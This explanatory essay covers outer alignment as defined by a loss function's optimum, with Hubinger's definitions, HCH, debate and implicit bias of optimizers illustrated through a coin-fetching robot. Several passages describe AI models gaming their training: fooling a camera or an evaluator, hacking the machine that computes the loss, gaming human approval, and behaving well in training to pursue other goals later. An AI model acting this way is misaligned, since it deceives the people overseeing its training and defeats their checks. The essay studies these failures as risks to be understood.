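# Many loss-minimizing solutions and definitions of outer alignment by a loss function's optimum

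## What are a loss, an optimum and the two halves of the alignment problem?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their builders want. Builders specify a neural network's behaviour indirectly, through a loss function, rather than line by line as in ordinary software. The loss function turns the network's outputs into a number, with lower being better, and a training algorithm searches for a network that scores well. At least two things can go wrong. The loss function may not fit what the builders want, or the search may find a network that scores well while pursuing something else. Roughly, the first is the problem of outer alignment and the second is the problem of inner alignment.

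Under one popular definition, a loss function is outer aligned if every network with the lowest possible loss would be aligned. Whether this is a good definition depends on how many such networks there are and how much they differ.

### How training lowers a loss

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a photograph, the formula returns, say, the probability that it shows a cat. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes for graduate students, begins with the most obvious loss for such a classifier, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the training examples is then the error rate. This is nearly useless for training, because a tiny change in one weight almost never flips an answer, so the error rate stays flat and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Practitioners instead train on a smoother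 loss, often the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and small changes in the weights now change the loss.

Training repeats one step a great many times. The algorithm draws an example, works out how the loss on it would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts all the weights slightly downhill:

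new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

This is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because each step uses a random example instead of the whole training set. Cho settles for this crude method because a modern network can have tens of billions of weights, too many for more sophisticated optimization methods, and the training set may be too large to go through at every step.

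The optimum is the lowest loss that any network in a stated class can reach, where the class might be all settings of the weights in one architecture. A network that reaches it is optimal. Nothing in the update rule above selects one optimal network over another. If several networks are optimal, the result depends on the initial weights and the path the algorithm took. The tendency to reach some optimal networks rather than others is called implicit bias.

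### Weights, functions and training outputs

Two networks can be "the same" in their weights, their function or their training outputs, and discussions of alignment often conflate these three senses. The weights are a list of numbers. The function is the rule those numbers implement, which determines an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever try. The training outputs are the function's values on the training inputs only.

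Many lists of weights give the same function. Take a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies its input x by a weight w, replaces a negative product with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight a. The output is 6x for positive x and zero otherwise, whether w = 2 and a = 3 or w = 6 and a = 1. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this kind of redundancy in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In their simplest case, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the list but not the function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. None of this redundancy affects behaviour, so a robot with its hidden units in a different order makes the same moves.

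Many functions can also give the same training outputs while behaving differently on other inputs. The standard toy task is XOR, which has only four possible input pairs. The right answer is 1 if exactly one of the two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent from random starting weights on networks with two hidden units and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families, which solve XOR with different functions.

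For example, the formulas |x₁ − x₂| and 1 − |x₁ + x₂ − 1| both compute XOR correctly on all four inputs, so a loss that scores only those inputs gives them the same value. But at the point (½, ½), where XOR is undefined, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1.

### Which loss?

"The loss" is also ambiguous. Cho distinguishes two kinds of risk, which here is another word for loss. The empirical risk is the average loss over the N examples in the training set, and the expected risk is the average over the distribution those examples come from. A distribution is a source of inputs together with their frequencies. We can compute the empirical risk, but we usually can't compute the expected risk because nobody knows the distribution.

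The two are nonetheless connected. For a loss between 0 and 1, and for one setting of the weights fixed before anyone looks at the data, Cho derives that the chance of a gap of ε or more between them is at most

2 × exp(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 0.02 or more is below one in a thousand. This assumes that the weights were fixed before the examples were drawn. Training instead picks the weights because they fit the sample, and covering that case takes further argument. The result also assumes that all the examples, including future ones, are independent draws from the same source, which Cho says in a footnote is certainly not true in reality.

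A stricter standard requires the lowest possible loss on every possible input, rather than on average. A function that meets this standard also has the lowest possible average loss over any training set and any distribution. But a function with the lowest average loss over a distribution may not meet the standard, because it can do anything on inputs the distribution never produces without changing that average. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish between networks that agree on all inputs, on one batch of data, or on average over a distribution. They note that agreement on average over one distribution does not guarantee similar performance on data from another.

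Calling a network "optimal" is incomplete without saying which inputs the loss covers. A network can be optimal on its training set, over the training distribution, or on every possible input, and these are very different standards.

### Reward in place of loss

Robots and game-playing programs often learn by reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward and higher is better. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a setup in which an agent receives observations from its environment and uses a policy to choose its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

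Reward is loss with the sign reversed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard et al., 2026) defines a reward as a negative cost, so a policy that maximizes expected total reward also minimizes expected total cost. The choice of sign is harmless, but discounting, which many reinforcement learning systems use to make later rewards count for less, is not always so. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) derives conditions under which discounting leads to a failure to reach the goal.

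Reinforcement learning code often contains a quantity named "loss" that is not a loss in the sense used so far. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of the company's Spinning Up course, warns that this quantity does not measure performance and that the data behind it depend on the current policy. Here, a policy's loss is its negative expected reward, up to a constant. The data still depend on the policy under this definition. A robot gathers its own data as it moves, so rooms it never enters contribute nothing to its score.

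### A robot, a maze and a coin

Suppose a company trains a robot to fetch coins. Each training run starts the robot at the left end of a new maze with one coin in it. The reward is 1 if the robot touches the coin before time runs out and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 minus the reward, so the optimum is 0. By an oversight, the coin is at the right end of every training maze.

The policy "go to the coin" takes the shortest route to the coin. The policy "go right" takes the shortest route to the right-hand end, whether or not the coin is there. In training they make the same moves and earn the same reward, 1 out of 1, in every maze. More mazes of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the coin would be at the right-hand end of those too. In the terms above, they are two functions with identical training outputs, and each corresponds to many settings of the weights.

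After the company sells the robot, a customer drops a coin in a dead end on the left. A robot following "go to the coin" fetches it, while one following "go right" travels competently to the far end of the maze and stops there, with a loss of 1.

Real agents have shown the same pattern as the invented robot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing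 levels" for levels where the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behavior, and the company's training mazes included none.

### Outer and inner alignment in 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the split between outer and inner alignment. The paper is theoretical, and its conclusion describes the work as still speculative. It starts from the idea that training is a search guided by an objective, and that the resulting network might itself carry out a search guided by a different one. The paper calls the loss or reward function used in training the base objective.

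Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably but doesn't qualify, because a person, not the cap, searched for a good design. Image classifiers generally don't qualify either. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

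The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the goal the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The inner problem applies only to models that are optimizers, because other models have no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective.

Oddly, under that restriction, whether a robot has an inner alignment problem depends on how it chooses its moves as well as which moves it makes. Suppose two "go right" robots make identical moves in every possible maze, but one simulates routes and picks whichever ends furthest to the right, while the other looks its moves up in an enormous table. They compute the same function and both leave the coin in the dead end, yet by the 2019 definitions only the first has an inner alignment problem. Many writers have since used the term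 more loosely, for any trained model that pursues something other than what the loss function rewards. According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, even experienced researchers often cannot tell inner failures from outer ones.

The outer half is harder than it first looks. The company wants coins and the reward is for touching coins, but a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced exactly the same numbers in every training maze. Hubinger and colleagues make this point with a maze in which every training door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" are equivalent objectives until a blue door appears. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger used the example of a green arrow that always marks the end of the maze, and argued that a model's behaviour in training cannot show whether it is heading for the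 arrow or for the end. In his account, that depends on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning everything besides the data and the loss that shapes how a model generalizes.

The 2019 definition of outer alignment compares a formula with an intention but gives no way to measure the distance between them. One remedy is to find the policy that does best by the formula and ask whether people would be happy with what it does, but this test is ambiguous when more than one policy is optimal. In the company's mazes, two policies are optimal, and only one of them fetches the customer's coin.

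## How is outer alignment defined by a loss function's optimum, and why?

The 2019 paper left open exactly what it means for a loss function to be aligned with a goal. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this question in January 2020.

The most literal answer starts from a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number for how much people want it. The loss L would then have to satisfy

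L = −aU + b

for some constants a and b, with a positive. A loss of this form ranks every policy, good or terrible, exactly as people would, and gets the relative sizes of the differences right too. Hubinger thought this nearly impossible to achieve. It is also more than anyone needs. Suppose the company with the coin-fetching robot values a coin at 1 and minds each scratch on the walls at 0.1, while its loss function charges 0.2 per scratch. The loss fails the test, although by either standard the best policy is to fetch the coin without touching the walls.

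Hubinger's alternative definition covers only the models that achieve the lowest possible loss. He called a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if all of these models are at least trying to do what we want.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Let X be the set of inputs and A the set of actions. A model M is a function from X to A, so it fixes an action for every input, and 𝓜 is the set of all such functions. A loss function L gives each model in 𝓜 a real number. Write l* for the lowest number that any model gets:

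l* = min L(M), taken over every M in 𝓜

Then L is outer aligned at optimum if every model M* with L(M*) = l* is trying to do what we want.

Suppose a world has two mazes, the first with the coin on the right and the second with the coin on the left, and two actions, right and left. There are four possible models. A loss that counts the coins missed in both mazes has one minimizer, the model that goes right in the first maze and left in the second, so this loss is outer aligned. A loss that counts only the coins missed in the first maze has two minimizers, that same model and the one that always goes right. If we grant that a robot that always goes right isn't trying to fetch coins, this second loss is not outer aligned, because one bad minimizer is enough to disqualify a loss, even if training would never produce it.

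Letting M range over all functions keeps the definition general, but Hubinger agreed with a reader that this set is far too large. A given architecture may be unable to implement a function that is optimal among all functions. Its own best models would then be different, so whether a loss function counts as outer aligned can depend on the class of models considered. Also, if every model has an alternative with a lower loss, no model is optimal and the definition is satisfied vacuously. For example, a loss equal to minus a robot's speed, with no limit on speed, would count as outer aligned.

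Another reader raised a more serious problem. For any optimal model, one could build a second that first breaks into the computer's operating system and then gives the same answer. A loss that depends only on answers gives both models the same score, so the second is optimal too. The reader concluded that no loss function with an optimum could satisfy the definition. Hubinger's position was that the function should include all of the model's input and output channels. Breaking into the operating system then counts as output, and a loss can penalize it. This preserves the definition in principle, but the loss function now has to score everything the machine does to its surroundings as well as its answers.

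Hubinger's definition requires an optimal model only to be "trying" to do what we want, not to do it without mistakes. He chose the weaker word because the optimum of his favourite training scheme is a group of people who would still make honest mistakes, and he wanted to count such a group as aligned. This property is usually called intent alignment. It fits awkwardly with models defined as functions. The route-planning robot and the table-reading robot make identical moves, so they are the same model under this definition, and either both are aligned or neither is. "Trying" therefore can't depend on what goes on inside the robot.

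### Why judge a loss function by itself?

People ultimately care about the trained model, which depends on the architecture and the training algorithm as much as on the loss. For a fixed training procedure, Hubinger considered a loss aligned if training with it produces aligned models. He still saw two reasons to judge a loss on its own.

One reason is that loss functions outlast architectures. Machine learning has become better at training image classifiers, but the plain convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, soon gave way to designs with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. A safety plan tied to the plain network would have gone out of date with it, while a plan tied to the task of classifying images would have gained from each new design. Hubinger called both examples silly and conceded that progress can make work on loss functions obsolete too.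 This is a reason to study loss functions separately, but it doesn't show that they should be judged by their optimum.

He relied on Goodhart's law for that, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the robot's reward comes from a camera that recognizes a real coin 95% of the time and a printed picture of a coin, held flat against the lens, 99% of the time. A weak training algorithm learns to fetch coins, with an average loss of 0.05. A stronger one learns to hold up the picture, with an average loss of 0.01. The loss function looks aligned only while the training algorithm is weak. Under Hubinger's definition, it isn't outer aligned with either algorithm, because the optimal policy is to hold up the picture.

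He framed the argument using a common taxonomy of four versions of Goodhart's law. In extremal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated in ordinary cases but not at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores tends to select for errors in the score as well. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

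Hubinger argued that alignment at the optimum almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal versions of Goodhart's law, since we would know that the relationship holds at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial versions could not occur at the optimum but could still cause problems on the way there. For example, training might produce a model that pursues a proxy for the goal, or one that behaves well in training in order to pursue something else later. Hubinger acknowledged that practical training never reaches perfect loss. His argument therefore also requires that alignment at the optimum make problems less likely before the optimum, which doesn't follow from the definition alone.

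### A training scheme with a known optimum

Hubinger wanted the definition so he could compare training schemes, and his test case was imitative amplification. In this scheme, a person answers hard questions with help from a model M. To judge whether a bridge design is safe, for example, the person can ask M smaller questions, perhaps about the steel or the wind. The person and M together, written Amp(M), should give better answers than M alone, so M is trained to imitate Amp(M). This improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M), and the cycle repeats.

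The loss is the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s, so it is zero when the two agree on every question, or M = Amp(M). Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly gives a person who consults copies of a person who consults further copies, and so on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named this tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020) says that reaching HCH would require perfect prediction on all possible inputs, and hence infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinitely long training. Critics later objected strongly to the infinite data requirement.

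Because HCH is the optimum, the loss is outer aligned exactly when HCH is aligned, which depends on the people in the tree. Hubinger hoped that careful instructions to them would make HCH safe, since they would do all the thinking in it. In January he had suggested telling them not to run arbitrary computer programs, because nobody could be sure how those programs would behave.

His readers were less sure. One pointed out that human society is also made up of humans, yet it does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. Another described an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, that corrupts one person in the tree, who then passes it on to the others. A third observed that HCH is easy to align if usefulness doesn't matter, because the instructions could forbid answering anything except simple arithmetic. Hubinger accepted that last point and restated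 his view, saying that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. That claim seems more defensible, though it rests on intuition about a tree no one could ever assemble.

HCH may also not be the only optimum. If the person passes every question to M and repeats the reply, then Amp(M) = M for every M, so every model has zero loss. HCH is the only solution when each chain of questions eventually reaches someone who answers unaided. The instructions given to the people therefore help determine both what the optimum is and whether it is safe.

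### Approval and debate

Approval-based amplification changes the scheme slightly. Instead of imitating the person's answer, M is trained to maximize the approval that the person, with M's help, gives to M's own answer. Hubinger worked out that the optimum is then no longer HCH but a tree in which people alternate with models, each model maximizing the approval of the part of the tree below it. Human approval is easy to game, and here models could game it at every level. HCH could become the optimum again if people wrote down their own answers first and then rated the model's answer by its distance from theirs. In January Hubinger had doubted that this would work, because people would still see the model's answer, which might change how they rate it.

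In debate, two models argue before a human judge, and each is trained to win. With two players there is no single loss to minimize, so outer alignment is defined by optimal play instead of a loss function's optimum. On Hubinger's account, debate is outer aligned if giving honest and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. In 2020 he considered it very much an open question whether this is the case. A complex argument may be harder to defend whether or not it is true, and nobody could inspect superhuman play in a game whose moves are arbitrary strings of text.

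Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved that honesty is a dominant strategy in debate for one class of problems, meaning that an honest player does as well as possible whatever the opponent does. In their protocol, the first debater, Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. The second debater, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to contest next. A human judges only the final claim.

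Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misreported at least one sixth of the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he finds a misreported one with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by pointing this out.

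The probabilities multiply with each round of the debate. With three rounds of 99 papers and a chance of 1/4 in each round, one debate exposes the lie with probability at least 1/64, and the chance that 300 repetitions all miss it is less than 1%. Checking every branch would require judging 970,299 claims.

This answers much of Hubinger's doubt, but only for problems that people can break down without such sensitivity, and it treats human judgments of the final claims as the standard of truth. A dominant strategy also need not be the only optimal one. If the original claim is true and Alice argues honestly, Bob loses whatever he does, so he scores the same whether or not he is honest. This tie doesn't affect the verdict on the claim, but it matters if developers hope that training will make Bob honest.

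A theorem about optimal play is one step in a longer argument about a trained system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, laid out the other steps for an AI research agent inside a company, using an earlier debate protocol. They call an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment an "asymptotic guarantee". Their version assumes that training comes close to optimal play in the debate game, and that systems this close make mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. It also assumes that continued training keeps the error rate below some ε during deployment, and that the deployment setting can tolerate that many errors. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Unlike Hubinger's 2020 definition, which concerns what a model at the exact minimum is "trying" to do, their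 argument allows training to fall slightly short of the optimum and limits the rate of mistakes.

Knowing the optimum can also count against a proposal. Microscope AI, one of the proposals in the overview, trains a model purely to predict data, and people then study its internals for knowledge instead of letting it act. The ideal predictor is often assumed to use the universal prior, which weighs every computer program that could have generated the data and favours the short ones. Christiano had argued that this prior is malign, because some of those programs would contain agents who shape the predictions for their own purposes. Hubinger concluded that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, though he noted that the argument concerns a limit no computer can reach and that practical approximations might be fine. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a reply that uses the same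 definition of outer alignment, argues that many prediction tasks are outer aligned and that the malign prior is an inner alignment problem.

### Later versions

The overview contains two different tests of outer alignment. In the introduction, Hubinger asked whether we would like a model that was trying to optimize for the given loss. For reinforcement learning, he looked at how models that perform optimally in the training environment behave in deployment. The company's reward function for the coin-fetching robot passes the first test, because a robot trying to earn the reward for touching coins would be useful in any maze. It fails the second because the policy "go right" is optimal in the training mazes but useless to the customer.

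Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summed up the overview's criterion as the question "Would the optimal policy for the specified loss function be aligned with us?" He had reservations about it, suggesting that when a physical machine computes the loss, the optimal policy is arguably always to hack the machine so that it reports a loss of zero. Hubinger was willing to call such hacking an outer alignment failure, because he considered the ways to hack a loss part of its specification. If Shah is right about optimal policies, nearly every real-world loss function would then fail at outer alignment.

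In November 2020 Hubinger published a revised set of definitions. Under these, an objective function is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. After a reader asked where the infinite data would come from, he explained in a footnote that he meant a model with optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, and he confirmed in discussion that this includes deployment. The customer's maze therefore counts, and "go right", which has a loss of 1 there, is no longer optimal. This makes the failure one of what Hubinger called objective robustness, the problem of getting a model whose apparent goal stays in line with the training objective, rather than a fault in the coin reward.

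The revision also changed the required property. A model was intent aligned if the optimal policy for its "behavioral objective", the goal it appears to pursue, would do nothing we would judge bad. This makes "trying" more precise, but it depends on a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour, and several goals usually fit the same behaviour.

By 2021 Hubinger had moved to a definition that does not refer to an optimum. Alex Turner's critical essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* quotes it. Hubinger proposes that developers begin with a training goal, a description of the kind of model they hope to get. Outer alignment is then the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that "a model that optimizes for that loss/reward function" would be a desirable training goal. Inner alignment is the problem of explaining why training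 would produce such a model.

Changing the definition from reaching the optimum to optimizing for the loss changes which models it covers. A clumsy robot that looks for coins but misses a few is optimizing for the reward without being optimal. A robot that follows the rule "go right" is optimal in the training mazes, but it may not be optimizing for the reward at all.

Turner objects to making such an optimizer the goal. If the loss comes from someone's evaluation of how many diamonds a plan will produce, a model that optimizes for the loss cares about getting good evaluations, and will look for plans that fool the evaluator. He would rather use the loss to shape a model that cares about diamonds. His argument applies most strongly to the 2021 wording. The January version requires only that every model with the lowest loss be trying to do what we want, whether or not it cares about its loss.

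| Version | Which models | Which data | All optima or "the" optimum | Property required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, January 2020 | All functions from inputs to actions | Whatever the loss covers | All | Trying to do what we want |
| Shah, 2020 | Policies | Unstated | "The" optimal policy | Aligned with us |
| Hubinger, November 2020 | Models in the limit of perfect training | Every input the model ever encounters | All | Intent aligned |
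| Hubinger, 2021 | Models that optimize for the loss | Unstated | Neither; the model may fall short of the optimum | Desirable |

*Misaligned by Design* (2025), which deals mainly with classifiers such as those that diagnose pneumonia, brings utility back into the definition. In this paper, a loss function achieves "external alignment" when it produces a model that, combined with a decision rule, maximizes the human's expected utility. The loss doesn't have to equal −aU + b. For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a loss that yields accurate probabilities is enough, as long as the decision rule is to treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 10%. But the definition is worded as though a loss function produced only one model.

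Shah's question similarly presupposes a single optimal policy. The phrase "the optimal policy" is harmless when only one policy is optimal, as with imitation of a tree of people whose every answer is fixed. The January definition avoids the assumption by quantifying over all minimizers. The November version does too at first, but it reintroduces the assumption by defining intent alignment in terms of "the optimal policy" for a model's behavioral objective.

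In the company's training mazes, more than one policy is optimal, so "the optimal policy" is ambiguous. There are at least three ways to fix the definition. If every optimal policy must be aligned, the coin reward fails because "go right" is optimal but misaligned. If one aligned optimal policy is enough, the reward passes because "go to the coin" is both optimal and aligned. If "the optimal policy" means whichever one training finds, whether the reward passes also depends on the training algorithm, but Hubinger wanted a way to judge the loss alone.

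## Why do large networks have many loss-minimizing solutions, and what picks among them?

The coin company's mazes have two optimal policies because of an oversight. Large neural networks have so many weights that they usually have a great many loss-minimizing solutions, even without an oversight in the data.

Requiring the network to give the right output for a training example imposes one condition on the weights. One condition on two weights, such as w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, leaves a line of solutions, and a second condition usually reduces the line to a point. In general, d conditions on n weights usually leave n − d directions in which the weights can move without breaking any condition. A network with more weights than conditions is overparameterized.

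### Cooper's theorem

The conditions on a neural network's weights are curved rather than straight, but the same count usually holds. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved this under four assumptions:

- The network has n weights and d training examples, with n greater than d.
- No two examples have the same input, and each has a single number as its right answer.
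- The network's output changes smoothly as the weights change.
- The loss is the sum of the squared errors, so it is zero exactly when every answer is right.

The set of weights with zero loss is then either empty or a smooth surface with n − d dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With a million weights and 10,000 examples, the surface has 990,000 dimensions. If each answer consists of q numbers, every example imposes q conditions and the surface has n − qd dimensions. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in this form in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* and note that almost every training set needs no such change.

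The proof starts by writing the d errors as a list. Near a typical solution, small changes in the weights can move each error independently, so requiring each error to be zero removes one dimension. This count can fail if two errors always move together at some solution. Sard's theorem, a standard result in geometry, implies that such coincidences are rare, and Cooper removes any that occur by shifting the right answers slightly.

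The phrase "either empty" covers the case where a network cannot fit its data at all. Cooper ruled out this case for ordinary layered networks whose last hidden layer has at least one unit per training example, provided the units output zero for negative inputs and rise smoothly for positive ones.

The argument shows how to choose weights that memorize the data. We can put the examples in some order and set the hidden units' thresholds so that the first unit is active on every example, the second on every example but the first, and so on. We then choose the output weights one at a time. The first weight fits the first example, and each later weight fits the next example without changing the outputs on earlier ones. Practical networks are rarely this wide, but this width is sufficient, not necessary. With fewer weights than conditions, however, there is generally no setting with zero loss.

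### Same function or different functions?

Cooper's theorem is about settings of the weights, and many settings may compute the same function. Suppose the earlier network, which has one hidden unit and weights w and a, is trained on a single example, x = 1 with y = 6. Two weights minus one condition leaves one dimension, and the solutions form a curve, aw = 6 with w positive. But every point on the curve computes the same function, so where training stops on the curve doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

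*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger case of this harmless kind, in a network that outputs the average of its hidden units' squared inputs. If two units receive 3 and 4, the squares add up to 25, and they still add up to 25 if rotating the weights changes those inputs to 5 and 0. The zero-loss solutions therefore form a continuous family with the same outputs. In the limit of very large inputs and small steps, training settled on the solution closest to its random starting weights. This bias has no effect on the trained network's outputs, so users couldn't detect it.

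In a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, by contrast, different weights always compute different functions, so any two zero-loss solutions disagree on some input. In a large network, some changes to the weights can leave the function the same, while others can change the function and still keep the loss at zero. The count n − d doesn't measure how much freedom there is of each kind.

### Four answers to one equation

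Suppose a linear model has a single training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Its loss is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times (1, 2), because the prediction is twice as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁. Starting from (0, 0), the model predicts 0, so the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and then to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. Each step halves the error and keeps w₂ at twice w₁, so the weights converge to (1, 2).

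If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, the model predicts 3 and the error is −2. Every step again adds a multiple of (1, 2), and the weights converge to (3.4, 0.8).

Many practitioners use adaptive methods such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In this example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so the division makes their steps equal. Starting from (0, 0), the weights converge to (5/3, 5/3). *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proved that AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all behave this way on squared-error problems where equal-sized steps can reach zero loss.

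Which solution training finds depends on how the model is parameterized as well as on the algorithm. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) describes replacing each weight with a square, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and running gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ from tiny equal values. Each u grows in proportion to its own size, with u₂ growing at twice the rate of u₁. By the time w₂ has reached 2.5 and the loss is zero, w₁ has hardly moved. As the starting values shrink towards zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5).

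| Procedure | Starting weights | Final weights | Training loss | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Equal steps on both weights | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ | Close to (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 0 |

All four models are optimal on the training set, and more training would not change them, because the gradient is zero once the error is zero. The training example also gives no reason to prefer one of their predictions over the others. If the true rule were y = 5x₁, the right prediction on (1, 0) would be 5, and all four predictions would be wrong.

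### Why gradient descent finds the nearest solution

For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent converges to the zero-loss solution closest to where it started, as long as the step size is small enough for it to converge.

Call the starting weights w₀ and the final weights ŵ. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so ŵ − w₀ is also a combination of the training inputs. Let v be any other zero-loss solution. Since v and ŵ give the same answer on every training input, v − ŵ is perpendicular to all of them. It is therefore perpendicular to ŵ − w₀, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

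|v − w₀|² = |v − ŵ|² + |ŵ − w₀|²

So v is farther from the start than ŵ. In the example, the squared distance from (0, 0) is 5 for (1, 2) and about 5.56 for (5/3, 5/3). When training starts from zero, the nearest solution also has the smallest weights overall, so it is called the minimum-norm solution.

The proof requires only that every step be a combination of training inputs. As Wilson and colleagues point out, this is true of stochastic gradient descent and the usual methods with momentum, so they all reach the same solution when started from zero. It isn't true of Adam, whose steps in the example are multiples of (1, 1), which is not a multiple of the training input (1, 2).

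Adam finds the solution that is smallest by a different measure. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a stripped-down version of Adam converges to the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible. In the example, that weight is 5/3, compared with 2 for gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, converges in the same setting to the solution whose matrix stretches inputs the least. The loss contains no term for any of these measures, although the bias can be written as an extra objective.

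Which kind of smallness is better depends on the problem. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem where the choice matters a great deal. The first feature of every example is its label, +1 or −1, and the second and third features are always 1. Each positive example also has one private feature, and each negative example has five. A private feature is 1 for its own example and 0 for all others. Only the first feature helps classify new examples.

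Suppose the training set has 60 positive and 40 negative examples. An adaptive method gives every relevant weight the same size, 1/4, and fits the training set perfectly. A new example shares no private features with the training examples, so only the first three weights affect its score. A new positive example scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.75, and a new negative example scores −1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.25. Both scores are above zero, so the model labels every new example positive. Gradient descent starting from zero weights also fits the training set perfectly, but it scores new positives 0.99 and new negatives −0.94, so it labels them all correctly.

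The researchers designed this extreme case for the purpose. They also trained deep networks on four tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and the adaptive methods again did worse on new data, even when their training loss was equal or lower. Even so, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes AdamW, a variant of Adam, as the dominant optimizer for pretraining language models, with Muon as a recent challenger.

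### Maximum margins in classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, for which the picture is a little different. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a linear score w·x, the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−y w·x))

The loss is always above zero. If w labels every training example correctly, then 2w has a lower loss than w, and 3w has a lower loss still. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit, but no finite weights bring it to zero. So strictly speaking, no model is optimal, and the loss vacuously satisfies Hubinger's January 2020 definition of outer alignment.

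The direction of w can still converge, and the direction alone determines how a linear classifier labels its inputs. Suppose the training set has a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, −2). Weights pointing along (1, 0) or (1, 2) label both examples correctly, but they give a new input at (1, −1) different labels. The margin, which is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example, is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and about 2.24 for (1, 2), the largest any direction can achieve here.

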